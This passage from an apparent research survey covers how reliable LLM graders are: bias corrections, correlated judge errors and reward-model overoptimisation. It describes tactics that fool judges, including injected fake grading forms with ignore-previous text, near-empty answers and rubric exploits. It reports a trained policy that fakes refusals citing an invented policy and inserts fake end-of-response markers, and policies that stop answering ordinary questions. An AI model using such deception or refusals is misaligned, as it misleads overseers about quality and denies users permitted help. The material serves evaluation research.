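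A grader's instructions can matter as much as the model it uses. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' judgements as the reference. Under the standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B passed every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. Youden's J rose from 0.05 to 0.30, which is still poor.

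The clearest recent evidence that graders still perform worse than experts also concerns research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

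Experts often disagreed about these proposals. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly held preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts match the labels on these 77% of the time.

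The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, though the gap between Fable 5 and the experts is probably real. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability did not guarantee good judgement on this task.

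Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. The 77% applies only to pairs of proposals selected for clear preferences. A single expert's view would be a poor standard for judging graders on an ordinary pair from this collection.

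### Position, length and style

Graders disagree with people partly at random and partly because of features of the output that have nothing to do with quality. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second, is the easiest of these biases to measure, because the tester only has to swap the two answers and ask again. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24% of the time. Much newer models still show position bias. On TASTE, swapping the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position, but the models that shifted most still tended to score worst.

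To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. The evidence that judges prefer their own style was weaker. GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points more than human voters did, and Claude-v1 by about 25. But both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the judges were biased towards themselves. An apparent preference is also hard to interpret because a model's own answers may be better.

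A grader's preference for its own style cannot explain the errors on TASTE, because one model wrote every proposal. Each proposal responded to a question about a research problem. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave this question too much weight, even though they saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs and 60% overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it matched the experts on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs, well below chance.

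Biases like these mean that a grader's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Youden's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Correcting a pass rate

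A developer who knows a grader's error rates can use them to correct a pass rate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of good outputs, $a$ the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and $f$ its false-acceptance rate. The expected pass rate is

$$p = a\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{a - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models. The grader in the table accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If it passes 72.5% of a new batch, the corrected estimate of the share of good replies is (0.725 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2), or 70%.

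The raw pass rate is only slightly too high here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If 30% of the replies were good, the grader would pass 42.5% of all replies, and if all of them were good, it would pass 95%. This grader's raw pass rate is too high whenever the true share of good replies is below 80% and too low whenever it is above that. It also makes every difference between two batches look a quarter smaller than it is.

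The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are themselves estimates. If the grader marks $n$ new outputs, and people have labelled $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}{(a-f)^2}$$

Marking more outputs shrinks only the first term. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled replies, the margin of error in the example stays at about five points either way, however many replies the grader marks. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepted 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. At all but a few levels of quality, confidence intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

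The denominator $a - f$ is Youden's J, which is small for a weak grader, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with the same error rates divided that gap by J and wrongly put Gemma 33.0 points lower, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero.

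### When the grader's error rates change

Suppose a developer trains the customer service model against the grader in the table. The model learns a habit, such as confidently promising a refund, that leads the grader to accept more of its bad replies. The false-acceptance rate rises from 20% to 50%, while the share of good replies stays at 70% and the grader still accepts 95% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
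|---|---|---|
| Replies that are good | 70% | 70% |
| Bad replies that the grader accepts | 20% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| Estimate with the original correction | 70% | 82% |
| Accepted replies that are bad | 8.3% | 18.4% |

The developer sees a 12-point gain that did not happen. The original labels and the formula were sound, but the labels measured how the grader treated the old policy's replies, and the new policy's replies are different. Only new human labels on the trained model's replies would reveal the change.

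Lee and colleagues require the grader's error rates on good and bad outputs to be the same in the labelled sample and the new batch, though the share of good outputs may change. This can be a reasonable assumption when the new batch contains the same kinds of replies in different proportions. It is a poor assumption for a policy in training, because optimisation favours outputs that the grader wrongly accepts. It can also fail between two models when neither was trained against the grader, as in Fiedler's biology test.

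Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing one correction. A shared correction can still mislead when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models and their true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

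### Using fewer human labels

If every new model needs fresh human labels, a developer could simply average those labels and ignore the grader. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People label a small sample, the grader marks that sample and a much larger one, and the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}} - \hat p_{\text{small}})$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of the small sample that people call good, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the grader's pass rates on the two samples. In the basic method $\lambda$ is 1. Suppose people find that 70% of 200 replies are good, and the grader accepts 72.5% of those replies and 74% of 20,000 others from the same model. The larger sample looks 1.5 points better to the grader, so the estimate becomes 71.5%.

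A refinement called PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance. In this example $\lambda$ is about 0.79 and the estimate is 71.2%. If a grader cannot tell good from bad, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate is just the human average, so a bad grader does little harm. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true gap was 4.8, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

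Prediction-powered inference needs labelled replies that resemble the batch it is estimating. If 70% of the labelled replies are good but only 50% of a later batch are, the grader in the example passes 57.5% of the later batch, assuming its error rates stay the same. The basic method subtracts the 2.5-point gap measured on the labelled replies and reports 55%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. Labelling a fresh sample from each batch avoids this problem.

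A grader saves more human labelling when its verdicts correlate more strongly with people's. If grading is free and unlimited, the fraction of human labels that PPI++ saves at a given precision equals the square of that correlation. The grader in the table has a correlation of 0.77, which squares to 0.59, so about 82 labels with the grader give the same precision as 200 without it.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on such savings. If the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the grader's verdicts are right. The saving is largest when all the grader's errors are rejections of correct answers, and even then it is only 44%. The limit matters most for the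 newest models, since a developer may have no grader more accurate than the model being tested.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which can reuse old labels, needs an even better grader. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same number of human labels for a direct estimate. If a grader is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be able to give the more precise result. At 85%, the correction is more precise only when about half of the outputs are good. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, none of seven judges met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

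Reward hacking further reduces the number of human labels the grader saves. When false acceptance rises from 20% to 50% in the customer service example, the squared correlation between the grader's judgments and people's falls from 0.59 to 0.28. The developer then needs about 144 human labels, instead of 82, to measure quality as precisely as 200 labels would without the grader.

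## Which bad answers graders accept, and whether different graders share the same errors

Agreement studies mostly use ordinary answers, which rarely trigger a grader's worst errors. Writing bad answers on purpose and counting how many the grader accepts is a more direct way to find them. Because these tests involve no training, they can show that a grader has an exploitable error and how many other graders share it, but not that a policy in training would find it.

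### Constant answers

In the most extreme test, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2025) built "null models", which give the same reply to every question, and ran them on three popular benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge compares each reply with one from a reference model, while on MT-Bench it gives each reply a mark out of 10.

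Replies that praised themselves or told the judge which verdict to give won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's grading form did far better. It closed the space reserved for the answer, told the judge to ignore what came before, and supplied a fake question with two blank answers. The judge then compared the blanks instead of the real answers, and the researchers had arranged them so that the null model won in either order. They improved the reply further with a random search that tried small changes to some added text and kept those that made the desired verdict more likely. The search used public questions, not those in the benchmarks.

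| Benchmark | Handmade reply | After the search | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts for length to stop models from winning by writing more, but the adjustment helped the null model because its reply was short. Without the adjustment, the win rates were 59.5% and 76.9%.

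The handmade reply hardly worked on other judges, winning 2.9% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. After a new search against each judge, the win rates were 95.4% and 95.1%, which suggests that all three judges had a similar weakness.

Two defences failed. The first was for the benchmark's owner to publish only reworded versions of the grading form and keep the real one secret. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, replies optimised on the reworded forms still won 92.1% of comparisons on the real one. The second was a filter for improbable text, which did not catch the handmade reply.

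### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a simpler weakness by accident, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the judge had a reference answer to each question. Early in one run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). Many were just stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge marked them correct.

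The researchers then tried ten such replies on other judges: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six opening words or phrases in four languages. The questions came from five collections covering mathematics and general reasoning.

| Grader | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one reply on one collection | Agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
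| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 86% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 96% |
| Master-RM | 0.1% | 2.9% | 96% |

Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted these results. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with GPT-4o 95% of the time but accepted two-thirds of the near-empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied which weaknesses reinforcement learning exploits, and tested General-Verifier, a model trained for grading. General-Verifier was 98.8% accurate on a policy's ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, but it accepted one opening phrase on 87% of competition mathematics problems.

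Larger models were not reliably better at rejecting near-empty answers. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest, but it was also a poor grader. False acceptance rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the largest models sometimes solved the problem themselves and compared the reference answer with their own solution instead of the answer they were supposed to grade. They suggest that this explains the second rise, but they did not test it. Asking judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several runs, did not reliably reduce false acceptance.

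Training the grader did help. Other researchers had already trained Multi-sub RM from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answers, cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, and trained Master-RM on the combined set. It accepted almost none of the near-empty answers. But most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B came from the original 160,000 answers, which had already reduced false acceptance from 12.6% to 1.1%.

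A grader can also accept few bad answers because it is too strict, and so reject many good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, describes a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of doctored wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check the work of agents. On tasks where the agent must change the state of a system, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of the attacks but only 23% of the valid solutions.

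### Long, hedged and contradictory answers

Some simple tricks for getting a higher score from a grader don't work. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive judges that compared answers with a reference. Two models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which cover science and other academic subjects, first normally and then in three other styles: writing at length, offering several possible answers when unsure, and giving the right answer first and a contradictory one later. All three styles generally lowered the average score. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, the smallest judge, which was so lenient on GPQA Diamond that it sometimes accepted every answer in a group.

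Pass/fail grading was harder to exploit than partial credit. On GPQA Diamond, offering several answers turned a fail into a pass in at most 9% of cases, but raised a partial-credit score in 13% to 49%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because a rise of a tenth of a point counted as a success under partial credit.

The lower averages show that answering in these styles doesn't raise a model's score overall, but the judges may still have accepted some bad answers. Under the second style's prompt, the model didn't need to be accurate, so its answers may have been correct less often. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four judges, accepted about one in eight near-empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A judge's resistance to one kind of bad answer is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training can adapt to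 its grader.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

A rubric can be wrong before any judge applies it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 169 tasks that demand a firm conclusion the supplied documents cannot support. For each task they wrote a certificate that records what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

In the test, a model first writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest one against the rubric. Finally, Opus 5 checks the designed answer against the certificate. The attack succeeds if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

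One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials. Under a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model, an answer of 0.0% earned full marks on one criterion, as if a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36.

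Across 150 tasks, the attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with nine other models in between. On 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. The attack never succeeded on these 45 tasks when the rubric came directly from the certificate, but this is partly by design, since the checker used the same certificate. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of these tasks, less often than the rubrics from seven of the eleven models. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can give an attacker a list of false claims to make.

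They also tried adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence. On the 45 hard tasks, the success rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5's rubrics, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol's, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5's. Only the drop for Sonnet 5's rubrics was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons.

### Whether training would find these answers

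A policy can easily produce the near-empty answers during training, because many ordinary solutions begin with the same phrases. Zhao and colleagues discovered these answers only because a policy had already produced them. The replies that won the benchmarks are much less likely to arise in training. The search that produced the strongest ones used the judge's probabilities to choose among hundreds or thousands of changes, and the text it added was mostly gibberish that a language model would rarely write.

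The attacks on rubrics are somewhere in between. They are ordinary prose, but the attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally cannot. Qin and colleagues also ran a small test without an attacker. A Sonnet model answered 18 of the hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubric, and the researchers selected the answer to each task that scored highest on a rubric written by an Opus model. The selected answer was honest in all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The other 5 tasks had none, so 28% of the selected answers violated the certificate, compared with 44% for a random choice.

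This kind of rubric therefore still helped in choosing among ordinary answers, even though a determined attacker could often beat it. But choosing the best of five answers is weak optimisation, and the test does not show what would happen over thousands of training updates.

### Whether a second grader would catch the error

A developer could use several judges and accept an answer only if all of them pass it. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of bad answers. If they all make the same errors, all three accept the same 20%, so the second and third judges add nothing.

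For two judges with false-acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint rate as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors on bad answers. With two rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.44, the result is 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 11%. The second judge then catches fewer than half of the first judge's false acceptances, instead of the 80% it would catch if the errors were independent.

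With three or more judges, the correlation between each pair no longer determines the answer. The table compares two cases in which every judge accepts 20% of bad answers and every pair has a correlation of 0.44. In the first, all the judges accept the same 10% of bad answers, and each judge independently accepts one in nine of the rest. In the second, 36% of bad answers are hard to spot. Each judge independently accepts five in nine of these and rejects all the others.

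| Judges that must all accept | Independent errors | Shared blind spot | Some answers harder to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

If the judges share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot bring joint acceptance below 10%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports that on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, estimates based on pairwise correlation understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often all the models failed together.

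A correlation of 0.44 is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this average among nine judges from seven model families on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. By a standard formula, nine judges with this correlation carry about as much information as two independent ones. In a second test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another for 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the average correlation was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed on many of these pairs, but on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

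Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

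Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random choice. That is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. The study also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

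These studies measure errors on ordinary questions. When answers are deliberately bad, a second grading model sometimes rejects many that the first accepts. On competition mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 28.2% of Zhao and colleagues' near-empty answers, while GPT-4o accepted 3.6%. On primary-school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted more of them than Claude did, at 21.5% compared with 4.7%.

Qin and colleagues tested the same question by giving 45 designed answers to three checkers. Opus 5 found certificate violations in 15 of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Gemini and GPT both flagged all 15 of the answers that Opus 5 flagged. No human judged the disputed answers, so the extra flags may be violations that Opus 5 missed or false alarms. Either way, the measured success rate of the attack depends heavily on the checker.

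Developers can detect some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", when exactly one must be true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because both have accepted the false one. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The test detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, in which at least one model rejected the true claim and so did not contradict itself.

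### Judges related to the training data

A judge can also share preferences with the model it grades. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger model, and may then use the stronger model, or a closely related one, as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this inflates scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model (a "student") on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

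Li and colleagues measure the bias by comparing the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates both judges give that student. For example, if GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 12 points, or 24%, above it. The preference leakage score is the mean of this percentage across the two judges, calculated for each judge's own student. The table gives the scores for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

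| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (e.g. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (e.g. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The effect depended on the models and the training method. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even though each judged its own student. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation, instead of writing answers for the student to imitate.

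Style explains part of the bias. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could identify which of three students wrote an answer with 82% accuracy. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score between GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it cannot show which one is right. Li and colleagues therefore tested remedies on answers that people had also compared, including some written by GPT-4's student models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a student's answer than wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 percentage points at first, 18.3 after changing the judge's prompt, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

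## Training experiments with a single overall judge

To test whether a policy will learn to write the bad answers that graders accept, researchers train it against one grader and periodically score its answers by a second standard that doesn't affect training. This standard is either a set of known answers or a reference grader, usually a larger model. If the training grader's score rises while the second score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training grader. If both scores rise, the policy has either improved or learned to exploit both standards.

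### Learned reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues established the design that later experiments followed. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. As they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model, the gold model's score for the policy's answers first rose and then fell.

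Two formulas fit the gold score, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose score is set to 0. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, it peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and returns to 0 at $d = 5$. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the value of $d$ at the peak and the peak score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data for up to 1,000 samples, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

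Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Later studies extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train no separate reward model. GPT-4's comparisons took the place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

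$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation brings nothing unless the reward model gets more data. The amount of data needed grows steeply, since doubling the useful $K$ means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million.

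True quality does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a KL penalty and used the average of two larger reward models as the reference score. After 600 steps, the reference score had risen only 34% to 59% as much as the training score, measured in standard deviations. But it had levelled off and was at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, which the researchers attribute to the penalty.

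The same experiment shows that the faults a policy learns depend on its reward model. Neither of the two training reward models could distinguish true statements from false ones. The one built on Qwen3 gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The one built on Llama gave higher scores to advice on how to look things up, and policies trained against it stopped answering most ordinary factual questions. The Qwen policy left 67% unanswered, up from 10%, and the Llama policy 98%, up from 21%. The reference score alone would not have revealed either fault.

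### Judges that reason before scoring

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for policies capable of manipulating the grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found such manipulation when they repeated the design with LLM judges. Their reference grader, gpt-oss-120b, gave each answer a mark from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 examples it had marked to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave only a mark. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The judges supplied the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b marked the policies'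 answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

With judges that gave only a mark, every policy ended up reward hacking. Most reached the top mark of 9 from their training judge, while the marks gpt-oss-120b gave them rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but did not prevent the hacking. Neither did KL penalties of four strengths, tested with the 14B judge.

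With 1.7B reasoning judges, the marks from gpt-oss-120b still declined, though less than with 1.7B judges that gave only a mark. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the marks kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these high marks came from deception.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy replied that it could not write text of any kind "per platform policy". It then printed a line that falsely marked the end of its response, added a comment that the response had correctly refused, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. In its reasoning, the judge, gpt-oss-120b, treated the invented ban as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The judge already had instructions to look for answers written to manipulate the score,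 and further changes to those instructions did not help. The policy used the same strategy throughout the 100 answers the researchers inspected.

The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6% with the benchmark's style correction and 85.6% without it. The corrected score put this 8B model above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts it scored only 39.1%, and the two Qwen policies did worse than the Llama policy. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. This policy made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request.

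A reference grader can expose reward hacking only where its errors differ from those of the training grader. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's marks and reasoning, so an answer that fooled one of them was likely to fool gpt-oss-120b too. A further experiment in the paper fits this explanation. The researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning to imitate, and the policies then got high marks only from their training judge. But imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was not used to train the judges and still preferred the deceptive answers.

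The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict any of this.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's marks for the policies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, mark only | 0.878 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 0.851 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.859 | High, through deception |
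| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 0.893 | High, through deception |

The two 4B judges differ by less than 0.01 in agreement but led to opposite results. The 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4B judge with imitation did, yet gpt-oss-120b rated the policies trained with the 14B judge much lower. No judge in the table produced a policy that was both honest and highly rated.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the opposite ranking for policies trained to write stories. Judges that reasoned agreed with the reference grader more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that only named the better story trained better policies in seven of eight settings, according to the same reference grader. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, which was right 79.2% of the time, trained a better policy than a later version that was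 right 82.3% of the time. The judge's size also mattered. For a 4B policy, the best training grader was a 14B judge that gave only verdicts.

The two studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a judge more successful, but in both, the more successful judges worked in the same way as the reference grader, which reasoned in one study and gave bare verdicts in the other. The reference grader may therefore have favoured policies trained by judges similar to itself. Raychev and colleagues also raise this possibility, and checked it by asking a different, larger Qwen model to compare the best outputs on 80 prompts. Policies trained with bare verdicts won 42 times, which is too close to even to settle the question. Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated policy's stories opened with the same line.

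### Checking against known answers

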